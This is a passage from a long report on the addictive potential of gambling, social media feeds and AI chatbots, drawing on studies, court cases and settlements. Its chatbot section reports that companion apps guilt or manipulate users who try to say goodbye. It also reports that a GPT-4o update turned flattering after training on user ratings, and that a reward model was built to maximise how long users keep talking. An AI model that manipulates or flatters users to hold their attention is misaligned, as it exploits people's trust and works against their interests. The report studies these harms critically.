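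Goss and Mangrum also report an awkward result near state borders. In counties within 15 miles of a state with legal betting, the share of people who bet rose only about 14 percent as much as in legal counties. Yet among people under 40 in those border counties, late payments on cards and car loans rose by more than in the legal states. They suggest that legal states spend betting taxes on helplines and support that their neighbours lack. Alternatively, something besides betting may have been making credit worse in both places.

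Industry representatives told Fortune that the pandemic could have distorted the results, and that earlier research on casinos had found no significant link with bankruptcy. A shock that hit every state equally would not affect a comparison between states, but the pandemic could still have distorted the results if states that legalised betting had recovered differently. Hollenbeck and colleagues compared 13 welfare and pandemic policies and found only one consistent difference: states with legal betting paid unemployment benefits for longer, which should have made their residents' finances look better.

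The three studies found that online betting pushed some households into financial trouble, but they can't show how many of the bettors were addicted, because someone who isn't addicted can also miss a payment after betting the rent once on a result he felt sure of.

### Debt and suicide

The Lancet commission lists a higher risk of suicide among the harms of gambling, and researchers have linked gambling suicides to debt. *Associations Between Coping Strategies and Gambling Disorders in University Students* cites a study of about 2,000 people with gambling disorder, who died at 1.8 times the rate of people without it, and at 6.2 times the rate between the ages of 20 and 49. Those figures cover deaths from every cause. Gambling can't account for all of the difference, because people with a diagnosis tend to be severe cases who often also have depression or drink heavily.

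So far, sports betting has not provided the clearer evidence about harm that it should. Hollenbeck and colleagues cite a study that found more calls to gambling helplines after online betting became legal, but inconclusive evidence on suicide. In New Jersey, calls to one helpline nearly quadrupled between 2018 and September 2024, according to Center for Health Journalism's *The Health Divide* (2026). But some of the increase may come from publicity, because betting advertisements carry helpline numbers.

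An inconclusive result is likely even if the danger is serious. Suppose that legalisation leads 3 percent of adults to bet, that a tenth of them develop a disorder, and that the disorder multiplies their risk of suicide by ten. The American suicide rate, about 14 per 100,000 a year, would rise by less than 3 percent. That increase would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between states and years, but it would mean about 1,000 more deaths a year nationwide. These assumptions are invented, but they show why a lack of clear evidence does not establish that the danger is small.

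### The same data for selling and for protection

Casinos were collecting data long before machine learning. Schüll reports that nearly 82 percent of local gamblers in Las Vegas belonged to loyalty clubs, which used cards to record how much members played and rewarded them with free meals and rooms. A betting app collects more data, including every deposit, stake, withdrawal and visit. Firms can train a model on this data to predict how much each customer will lose and which offer will bring back someone who has stopped.

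In April 2025 the city of Baltimore sued DraftKings and FanDuel, the two largest American sportsbooks, over this kind of targeting. The city alleges in its complaint that detailed user data, combined with orders to staff to keep customers betting, can break down the defences of people with a gambling disorder. Daily Citizen's *Sports Betting Harms Kids and Communities*, from a Christian campaign group that opposes gambling, quotes the passage. The firms publish too little about their models for outsiders to check the allegation.

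A marketing model that maximises deposits can target addicted gamblers even if it wasn't built to identify them and nobody at the firm intends it. If people who are losing control respond to a free bet by depositing $500, and other customers deposit $20, the model will learn to send the free bets to the first group.

Firms also use machine learning to detect harm. Developers typically train a model on the betting records of customers who later asked the firm to ban them. The firm then uses it to find current customers who behave similarly, for example by depositing more and more, betting through the night or cancelling withdrawals. The firm can respond with a message, a spending limit or a phone call. Many people with a gambling problem never ask for a ban, so the model will miss some of them. It will also flag some heavy bettors who can afford their losses.

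A bigger difficulty is that the customers most at risk are often the most valuable. Fortune reports a finding that 71 percent of legal gambling revenue in Connecticut comes from problem and at-risk gamblers, who are 7 percent of residents. Daily Citizen's *Online Sports Betting Significantly Worsens Financial Health, Study Suggests* reports that the bookmaker PointsBet made 70 percent of its profits in one year from 0.5 percent of its customers. Both figures are more extreme than Courtwright's 10 to 20 percent. A firm with customers like these would lose much of its income if it acted on every warning, which is a good reason for a regulator to set the threshold.

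### How much of the damage is lost money?

Slot machines and betting apps take money on every bet, while a free feed or chatbot takes mostly time. If nearly all the harm from gambling is financial, gambling is a poor guide to the harm free products might do.

Schüll told MIT News that everyone assumes the harm is the money, and that "the 'zone' is really what's driving this experience". She is convincing about why people play, but a person's motive can be quite different from what ruins her. Mollie wanted absorption, and what it cost her was her pay and her life insurance. Give her a free machine that absorbs her equally well, and she keeps both. She might still lose sleep, her job and time with her son Jimmy. (He was in the room during the interview, playing a video game set in Las Vegas, and announced that he had lost 95 pretend dollars.)

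The best evidence on legal betting concerns financial harm, partly because that is what researchers looked for. *Legal Sports Betting Linked To Food Insecurity, Study Finds*, on a campaign site, describes a study that looked beyond finances. It reports that legalisation in nine states left about 284,000 more households without enough food, and that changes in mental health, employment or earnings explained little of this. The obvious remaining explanation is that people had spent their food money on betting. Debt also contributes to some gambling suicides, and could plausibly break up marriages and lead to theft.

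Most of the measured harm therefore probably depends on money, though no one seems to have worked out the share. Applying the bankruptcy or mortality figures for gambling to a free app would be a mistake. The compulsion carries over more easily, because only three of the nine signs of gambling disorder in the DSM-5 are directly about money. Someone playing for free could in principle meet the other six, which is more than enough for a diagnosis. People with gaming disorder are in roughly this position.

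Money also sets a limit on gambling. Schüll's players had to stop when their winnings ran out. She opposes slowing the machines down because people might play for longer on the same budget. A free feed lacks even this crude limit, so its heaviest users could lose more hours to it than a gambler has the money to play. Those losses would also be harder to detect, because no bureau records lost sleep or neglected children the way credit bureaus record late payments, which they do thoroughly enough for economists to find a change of 0.31 percentage points.

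## Social media feeds

More than 5 billion people use social media, for an average of over two hours a day, as Allcott, Gentzkow and Song note in *Digital addiction* (2026). None of the drugs in the earlier cases had nearly as many users. In the formula *N* × *t* × *h*, *N* is very large and fairly well known. The dispute is about how many users are addicted and how badly they suffer.

### How a feed chooses the next post

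Someone who opens Instagram or TikTok could in principle see any of billions of posts. The software first cuts these to perhaps a few thousand candidates, taken from accounts the person follows and from posts that held the attention of people with similar habits. A model trained on users' past behaviour then predicts what this person would do with each candidate, such as like it, comment on it or watch it for a certain number of seconds. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

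score = *a* × P(like) + *b* × P(comment) + *c* × expected seconds of viewing

Real systems have more terms than this. The post with the highest score usually appears first, but other rules add variety, remove banned material and make room for advertisements.

The company that runs a feed chooses how much each predicted reaction counts toward a video's ranking. Suppose a cooking video has a 30 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a comment. A video of two people arguing has a 5 percent chance of a like and an 8 percent chance of a comment, and the viewer would probably watch either one for 20 seconds. If a like is worth 1 point, a comment 10 and a second of viewing 0.05, the cooking video scores 1.4 and the argument 1.85, so the feed shows the argument first. If a comment is worth only 1 point, the scores are 1.31 and 1.13, and the cooking video comes first. When Twitter published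 part of its ranking code in 2023, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like.

A single post rarely determines whether someone comes back the next day, so companies rely mostly on experiments to increase return visits. They test two sets of ranking weights on separate random groups of users, then keep the set that brings more people back. In the New York Times article *How TikTok Reads Your Mind* (2021), Ben Smith described an internal TikTok document that listed retention and time spent as the company's main targets.

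In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues measured how much ranking adds to the time people spend on Facebook and Instagram. For three months in 2020, they gave thousands of consenting users a feed with the newest posts first. These users spent roughly a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram than people who kept the ranked feed. Some of the Instagram users spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead. Ranking therefore accounted for a modest part of use. It may account for more now, because feeds rely much less on posts from friends and more on short videos from strangers.

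Other features affect when people stop and start. Infinite scroll loads more posts before the user reaches the bottom, so they never reach a last page where they might decide whether to go on. Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it. In a study of 76 Netflix users, Schaffner and colleagues (2025) had some turn autoplay off, and those users watched less each day. Notifications reach people who have already put the phone down. When they open the app, they may find a message from a friend or nothing of interest, which is the same kind of unpredictable reward that a slot machine gives.

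### How much of their own use do people want?

Economists split addiction into two measurable parts. One is habit formation, in which using something today makes a person use more of it later. The other is a lack of self-control, in which people plan to cut down and then don't. In 2020, Allcott and colleagues tested for both in about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook ads. Each participant installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

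To test for habit, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 39 percent, or 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, the group was still using these apps for 12 minutes a day less than the control group. To test for self-control, the researchers let another random group set daily limits that blocked an app once the time ran out. The limits were optional, but 89 percent set one, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. They were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which they would have had no reason to do if they already used these apps as much as they wanted.

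Allcott and colleagues put these results into an economic model and estimated that participants would use social media 31 percent less if they had no self-control problems. That is 48 minutes a day, or about 290 hours a year. The estimates varied widely between participants, with self-control problems adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of them and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent.

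The 31 percent figure is a share of the time people spent, not the share of users who are addicted. It also doesn't measure the effect of addictive design, since the experiment didn't change any feature of the apps, and people have trouble limiting television and snacks too. The total includes web browsers, so some of the unwanted time may not have been on social media. The researchers also guided people through choosing their limits, and they think offering the tool alone would have had less effect.

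Other facts suggest the estimate could be too low for today's users. It rose when the researchers reweighted their sample to resemble the American population, and they ran the experiment before short videos had taken over most feeds. The participants were adults with an average age of 34, although the main effects were similar among those under 30.

Most participants seem to have had only a weak compulsion, since a reward of about $2.30 a day was enough to make them give up almost an hour of use. This is not conclusive, because small payments also help some cocaine users abstain, but few people would expect a heavy smoker to cut down by 39 percent for that amount.

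### Leaving alone and leaving together

If feeds seriously harmed the average user, people should feel much better when they stop using them. In a trial that Allcott and colleagues published in 2020, people who deactivated Facebook for four weeks improved by 0.09 standard deviations on an index of well-being, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. In a much larger trial published in 2025, five extra weeks without Facebook or Instagram improved scores on a similar index by about 0.05 standard deviations. The benefit of leaving Facebook seemed to come mainly from people over 35, and the benefit of leaving Instagram from women under 25.

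The people who were paid to cut down also improved by 0.09 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues put this at 25 to 40 percent of the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help therapy, which is respectable for something that requires no therapist. But most of the gain came from better concentration and less distraction, and happiness, depression and anxiety did not change significantly. The participants also knew they had cut down, so anyone who expected to feel better might have reported feeling better. On the other hand, a few weeks may be too short to rebuild friendships or sleep habits that years of heavy use have damaged.

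Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse reduces American users' welfare by about $20 billion a year. They compare this with estimates that a single platform gives users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year, and point out that people can overuse a product and still benefit from it overall.

An experiment with more than 1,000 college students complicates such estimates. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, which by the usual reasoning means the students valued both. But when the researchers offered to deactivate the accounts of other students at the university as well, the average user was willing to *pay* $28 to have everyone off TikTok, including themselves,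 and $10 to have everyone off Instagram.

These students therefore stay on TikTok partly because they would lose out if they were the only ones to leave. This is different from addiction, since a student with excellent self-control may still stay. Neither addiction treatment nor a personal time limit would help this student, because the problem is that everyone else is there. The results come from American students and may not apply to older users, but they weaken any argument that a product must be good for people because people would demand money to give it up.

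### Two percent or a quarter?

Estimates of how many users are addicted differ more than tenfold. According to The Independent, the lowest well-known figure comes from Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood, who surveyed 380 American Instagram users with an average age of 44. About 2 percent had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction, but 18 percent considered themselves addicted.

Anderson and Wood think that most heavy use is a habit, that news stories have taught people to call it an addiction, and that the word does harm. In a second experiment, they prompted some users to think of their use as an addiction. According to a press release from Nature Asia (2025), these users felt less able to control their excessive use and blamed both themselves and the platform more for it. But according to a comment in The Independent, people who regard constant checking as normal may not see it as an impairment,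 in which case the 2 percent figure could be too low.

Higher estimates come mostly from looser thresholds. Researchers often use the Bergen scale, which measures how often a person has had each of six symptoms, such as withdrawal or conflict with other activities. Each answer scores from 1 to 5, for a total of 6 to 30. *Life Satisfaction and Instagram Addiction among University Students during the COVID-19 Pandemic* uses a cut-off of 24, which requires an average answer of 4. *Hooked on virtual social life* uses 19, which a person can reach with five answers of 3 and one of 4, and reports that 5 percent of its sample scored that high.

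The psychologist Cecilia Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale in *Prevalence of social media addiction across 32 nations* (2021). They pooled 63 samples and estimated that 5 percent of people were addicted by the strictest definitions, 13 percent by intermediate ones and 25 percent by loose ones. Allcott and colleagues used an even looser test and found that 41 percent of their participants often or always had at least one sign of more severe addiction, such as losing sleep to a phone.

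The World Health Organization's European office reported that 11 percent of adolescents showed signs of problematic social media use in 2022, up from 7 percent in 2018. For adults, the strict estimates of 2 to 5 percent best fit the ordinary meaning of addiction, because they count only people who have several symptoms at once. Even these estimates rely on self-report questionnaires, with no interview to establish whether the use has done serious harm. But 2 percent of 5 billion users would still be 100 million people, more than the 80 million adults whom the Lancet commission counted as having a gambling problem.

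### Teenagers and the history of panics

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), by Amy Orben, a psychologist who studies technology and adolescent mental health, opens with this example. Orben describes a cycle in which a new medium becomes popular with the young, adults become alarmed and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing, because little of what they learned about the last medium seems to apply. Before they finish, a newer medium arrives and people start worrying about that instead.

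Orben criticizes the cycle for producing evidence too slowly to be useful, but she doesn't conclude that every such worry is false. Others see the history as a reason to doubt the present alarm, since radio dramas did not ruin the generation that grew up with them.

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose book *The Anxious Generation* (2024) blames smartphones and social media for a decline in teenagers' mental health, replies that past false alarms can't show that this one is false. He adds that young people spend far more time each day on their phones than earlier generations spent with a radio, and that many of them say they dislike how it affects them. The history of panics also leaves out warnings about other products that proved right. Doctors were worried about amphetamine in 1937, and it would have been a mistake to dismiss their concerns because earlier fears about coffee had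 proved unfounded.

In a regular CDC survey, the share of American high-school girls who felt persistently sad or hopeless rose from 36 percent in 2011 to 47 percent in 2019 and 57 percent in 2021, during the pandemic. Haidt argues that no explanation other than social media fits both the timing and the greater effect on girls. Sceptics reply that the trend is weaker or absent in some countries with just as many phones, and that teenagers may have become more willing to report distress.

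Studies of individuals have not settled the matter. Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being. Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge fairly objected that this average mixed television and gaming with social media, and boys with girls. They found a clearer link when they looked only at girls and social media, but it is still only a correlation.

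Better evidence on cause comes from Facebook's early years, when it opened to one American college after another. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), compared students at colleges that had just got Facebook with students at colleges still waiting, and found that its arrival made mental health worse by about 0.085 standard deviations. They attribute this mainly to students comparing themselves unfavourably with others. Facebook then had no ranked feed, infinite scroll or autoplay, so the study supports the claim that social media can harm young people without showing that addictive design causes the harm.

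As a rough estimate, if sadness follows a bell curve, the rise from 36 to 47 percent by 2019 requires the whole curve to shift by about 0.28 standard deviations. An effect of 0.09, the largest in the deactivation trials, would explain about a third of that. The share could be larger, because years of use may affect a 13-year-old more than a month away affects an adult, or smaller, because most teenagers already used social media in 2011. So feeds could plausibly have contributed substantially to the decline without being its main cause. Good trials with teenagers would narrow the range, but nearly all the large ones so far have used adults.

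### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury became the first to decide whether social media companies were liable for addictive design. The plaintiff was a 20-year-old Californian known in court as Kaley or KGM. She started using YouTube at 6 and joined Instagram at 9 or 11 (reports of her testimony differ). She testified that she was on social media "all day long", ran to the school bathroom to check her likes, and developed depression and body dysmorphia. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, as defendants.

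A federal law known as Section 230 protects companies from liability for what their users post. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, report that the judge therefore told jurors to disregard the content Kaley had seen. Her lawyers concentrated on infinite feeds, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters. Critics consider this a way around the law. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that the lawyers relabelled editorial decisions about other people's content as product defects. Design and content are hard to separate in the case of ranking, because an endless feed holds people's attention only if it shows posts they want to see.

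Her lawyers also relied on the companies' own documents. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) quotes one: "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." The best-known internal messages come from a filing made public in November 2025 in the related federal litigation. In a 2020 chat, a Meta researcher called Instagram a drug, and a colleague joked that they were "basically pushers". Meta has said that the plaintiffs' lawyers quoted selectively. The company's internal data on compulsive use would be much better evidence than that joke.

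Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the company by asking the jury why people would keep using the product if they weren't having a good experience. They may be addicted, or they may stay because other people do, which would explain why some college students would pay to have everyone leave.

Nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each point. They voted 10–2 that both companies had been negligent and had harmed Kaley, and 9–3 on the damages, according to Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict* (2026). They awarded her $3 million in compensation and another $3 million to punish the companies, and assigned 70 percent of each sum to Meta:

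| | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $2.1 million | $2.1 million | $4.2 million |
| Google (YouTube) | $0.9 million | $0.9 million | $1.8 million |

Meta takes in $4.2 million about every 11 minutes, but the case was a test for about 2,000 others, so far more money was at stake. In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta and YouTube appealed in July, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports.

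### What a jury can establish

The jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming one person, Kaley. In a civil case, jurors need only find this more likely than not. They could accept that her troubles had several causes, including the abuse at home that her medical records described, and still find the companies liable. No one can observe how Kaley would have grown up without a phone, so a scientist who wants to know whether Instagram causes depression has to compare many users with similar people who don't use it.

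The verdict therefore provides no transition rate or estimate of average harm. Lawyers also choose test cases, and Kaley's was unusual even among heavy users because she had started so young. According to YouTube's data, she watched Shorts, its endless feed of brief videos, for about one minute a day on average. The jury could still hold YouTube responsible for autoplay and other features she had used as a small child, but a minute a day would be weak support for any general claim about endless video feeds.

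The verdict still has some value as evidence. Jurors heard roughly a month of testimony and saw documents that outside researchers could not have obtained, so they were well placed to judge what executives knew. They concluded that both companies knew, or should have known, that their products were dangerous to minors, and that both had failed to warn adequately of the danger. A New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million the day before, but that case was mostly about child predators and misleading statements on safety, so it adds little on addiction.

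### Meta's settlement with the states

Meta faced a larger case in August, when a federal trial began in Oakland over claims by state attorneys general that it had addicted children and hidden the risks. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company focused on how often and how long people used its products, even at the expense of their well-being. On 26 August, eight days into the trial, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and the judge approved the deal the same day. Meta admitted no wrongdoing (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*).

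Under a settlement with states, Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, according to MLex (2026), and about $5 billion more if its rivals accept similar terms. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that Meta's 2025 revenue was $201 billion. At that level, even the full $17 billion would cost Meta only about three days of revenue a year.

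The changes to the product matter more. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta* (2026) list the main terms for users under 18:

- A limit of two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook combined, which only a parent can lift.
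- Compulsory pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again at 60 and 90 minutes.
- A block on use between midnight and 6 a.m., and no notifications at night or during school hours.
- No visible counts of likes, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
- The option of a feed that isn't personalised.

Several of these terms restore the stopping points that infinite scroll and autoplay removed. The experiments partly support them, since people with time limits used social media less. But those people were adults who had chosen their own limits, and a teenager who wants to get around a parent's limit may behave differently. The option of an unpersonalised feed will probably do the least, because teenagers have to choose it, and a feed without ranking reduced use only modestly even when researchers imposed it. Jackson reports that some critics doubt the deal's terms would have survived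 a constitutional challenge if a law or a court had imposed them.

The states also tried to deal with users moving to other platforms. If Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube adopt comparable terms, the limit becomes one hour a day on each platform and lasts ten years instead of five. A teenager could still spend an hour on each of four apps, but no company would lose users to a rival just for protecting them. Neither Google nor TikTok had commented when the settlement was announced. The second Los Angeles trial ended without a verdict because Meta settled during jury selection and Snap did the same a few days later, as Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports.

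The settlement could produce better evidence than the trials did. For five years, an independent auditor will assess whether the measures work. The limits also end at 18, so researchers could compare the sleep and mood of users a few months under 18 with those of otherwise very similar users a few months over. This comparison would require access to Meta's data.

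## Companion chatbots and general assistants

A chatbot writes each reply for one person, while a social media feed has to find a post that suits the viewer. Some chatbots, such as Replika and those on Character.AI, are built as companions, but people also turn to general assistants such as ChatGPT for company. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, 33 percent of whom had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year. Most of that use was of general assistants, and 4 percent of adults used AI this way daily.

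### Training a chatbot to keep people talking

A language model can write many different replies to the same message. To steer it towards good ones, developers often train a second program, called a reward model, to predict what score each reply would get. Scores from experts who check facts make the chatbot more accurate. If the scores instead measure how long people stay, the chatbot learns to do whatever makes them stay, even if nobody at the company knows what that is.

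Chai Research, which runs a companion app, published a detailed account of training for use. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, started with 50 million partial conversations from the app. They gave each of the chatbot's replies a label:

- 1 if the user sent at least *K* more messages after it
- 0 if the conversation ended sooner

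They trained a reward model to predict this label. For each user message, the chatbot then drafted four replies, and the app showed the one with the highest predicted score. In live tests this made conversations up to 70 percent longer.

The researchers also tried a second label, which recorded whether the user had pressed a button to ask for a different reply. They then followed separate groups of new users for 30 days and compared them with a group whose chatbot had no reward model:

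| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Replies chosen to keep people talking lengthened conversations the most, but replies that people were unlikely to reject were twice as effective at bringing them back a month later. A company that wants loyal users would therefore be unwise to aim only for long sessions.

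Some of the gain in retention may be a real improvement, since people who rarely reject a reply may be getting better ones. Irvine and colleagues assumed that users who stayed longer and came back were enjoying themselves, so we can't tell from their figures whether the chatbot became a better companion or a more addictive one. Their chatbot was tiny by current standards, and adding training data was still making conversations longer when they stopped.

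### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known mistake of this kind came from training on users' ratings rather than the time they spent chatting. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* admits that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

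People tend to approve of praise, and the training rewarded what they approved of. The episode doesn't show that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to take up more of people's time, but usage can influence which model the company chooses to release. Before a release, it tests candidate models on a small share of users and looks at usage patterns as well as ratings.

Chatbots in general have become friendlier. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had another AI grade how far each one tried to build a relationship with the user. The average score rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The researchers suspect that developers rely too much on what people prefer in a single short conversation.

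### What OpenAI tests now

In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. By August 2026 these tests included long conversations with simulated users who try to draw the model into unsuitable replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that 96.1 percent of one new model's replies on emotional reliance complied with company policy, compared with 98.9 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI considered the two largely comparable and saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the new model on real users. The simulated conversations are deliberately difficult, so these figures are a poor guide to ordinary use.

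The rules have become fairly explicit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with anyone. OpenAI also trains it not to engage in romantic role-play with users it believes are under 18, and ChatGPT encourages teenagers to take a break during long sessions.

All of these tests grade what the chatbot writes. A suitable reply could still come in the fifth hour of a conversation that the user had meant to end after ten minutes. To find out whether a model is addictive, a company would have to follow its users for months and ask whether they had tried to cut down.

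### Companions that resist a goodbye

Companies that make companion apps earn money from subscriptions, extra purchases and advertising, so they have a direct interest in longer use. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps behave when someone tries to leave. In 200 conversations on each app, GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye.

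On five of the apps, an average of 37.4 percent of the replies put emotional pressure on the user. Some told the user it was too soon to leave, and others hinted at something worth staying for or implied that the chatbot would suffer. The rate ranged from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies.

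Surprisingly, Chai had the lowest rate of the five, even though it had published a method of training for retention. Such training evidently doesn't have to produce clinging goodbyes. They might also appear without it, for example because a chatbot playing a lover imitates the lovers in fiction.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether this pressure keeps people talking. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. People who got an ordinary goodbye stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. Those whose chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing stayed for an average of 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Four other tactics also kept people talking longer, including one in which the chatbot described grabbing the user by the arm.

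Curiosity and anger explained much of the extra engagement, and enjoyment explained none. In three-quarters of 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, the user repeated that they wanted to go. Many were just being polite, such as one who offered to come back after eight that evening.

This is good evidence of addictive design in a narrow sense, because the tactics kept people chatting after they had decided to stop. The effect was only about 80 seconds, though, and people say goodbye in a minority of conversations. In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would abandon the app. A company might therefore keep the tactics if it tracked only the length of each session, but remove them if it tracked users over a month.

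### Four weeks with a chatbot

Longer trials come closer to showing whether chatbots are addictive. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic, making nine groups.

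By the end of the study, people who had spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. The researchers adjusted for each person's starting score but didn't control how long anyone talked, so people who were getting lonelier may have talked more. Loneliness fell slightly across the sample, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the season, caused the drop.

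The randomised comparisons are harder to explain as addiction. People assigned the expressive voice used ChatGPT about 40 percent longer each day than people assigned text, but they were less dependent on it for a given amount of use. Heavy users assigned impersonal topics were more dependent than those who chose their own, so emotional conversation isn't the only route to dependence.

Use was also very light, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the instructions required. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. Dependence scores were close to the bottom of the scale after the first week. The trial could detect small shifts among ordinary people, but it was unlikely to detect an addiction.

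Kirk and colleagues varied how much a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. In Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internal workings are open to outsiders, they found a pattern of activity that corresponded to relationship-seeking. They made five versions of the model by adding or subtracting measured amounts of this pattern. The versions ranged from one that was formal and distant to one that joked, expressed feelings, talked about its supposed experiences and showed an interest in the user's life. Each of the 2,028 participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

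The purpose was to see whether wanting and liking, the pull towards a reward and the pleasure it gives, would come apart as they can in drug addiction. To some extent they did:

- **Liking fell.** In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points.
- **Wanting rose.** The researchers' main sign of attachment was how sad people felt when conversations ended. It was 6 points higher with the warm versions and increased over the month. People who had used a warm version also became more interested in having an AI companion in future.
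- **Health didn't improve.** After a month, the warm versions had made no measurable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or social contact.

Kirk and colleagues also looked at individual patterns and found that 23 percent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. This figure includes people who used the cold versions, so it should not be read as an addiction rate. The researchers estimate that a warm version produced this pattern in one extra person out of every 23, which implies rates of roughly 25 percent with a warm version and 21 percent with a cold one. Most of the people who showed the pattern with a warm version would therefore have shown it with a cold version too. When people talked to a warm version about emotional subjects, the estimate rose to one extra person in every 11.

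Sadness at losing the chatbot is also a mild form of wanting. It rose mainly in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose access, and people can be sad to lose something without being addicted to it. The trial couldn't show whether any participants would have struggled to stop, because they talked to the chatbot for a few minutes at set times.

Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm chatbot, and the warmest version put people off, a pattern with no close parallel among drugs. On a scale from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), the effects were strongest at about 0.5, and the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.3. Companies could therefore still increase attachment by making chatbots somewhat warmer, but this method works only up to a point.

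*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a smaller trial in which participants either talked to a companion or played word games such as Wordle every day for 21 days. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which summarises the results for 183 people, reports that the word games were more habit-forming four weeks later. Few people would call Wordle a public health problem, so a daily habit is poor evidence of addiction unless it also does some harm.

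### Relief from loneliness

Companion chatbots help some lonely people, at least for a while. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to a companion temporarily reduced loneliness, particularly when people felt heard. In other experiments, structured mental health programmes delivered by chatbot reduced anxiety and improved well-being, especially among lonelier users. A ban on companions would remove these benefits, which matter to people who have nobody to call in the middle of the night.

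The same review describes research on longer use, in which people turned to a companion because they were lonely and then became more isolated. Both findings could be right, because an experiment that measures loneliness straight after a conversation can detect the relief but would miss any loss of friendships, which would take months to appear. Kirk and colleagues saw a weaker form of this pattern within four weeks. The warm chatbots improved people's mood during each conversation, but the boost shrank over time and left no lasting gain.

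*Living with AI Companions* (2026), the longest study here, lasted about a year. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again. People who continued to rely on AI for companionship tended to have lower well-being, apparently because they had less contact with other people. The analysis adjusted for the high dropout rate, but a survey can't fully separate the effects of a companion from the effects of whatever made someone want one.

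By the second survey, 108 of the 439 users had stopped using chatbots altogether. About a quarter had quit within a year, a far larger share than among smokers. Some of the 108 may have been casual users who lost interest, which would weaken the comparison because casual smokers are rare.

### Taking the chatbot away

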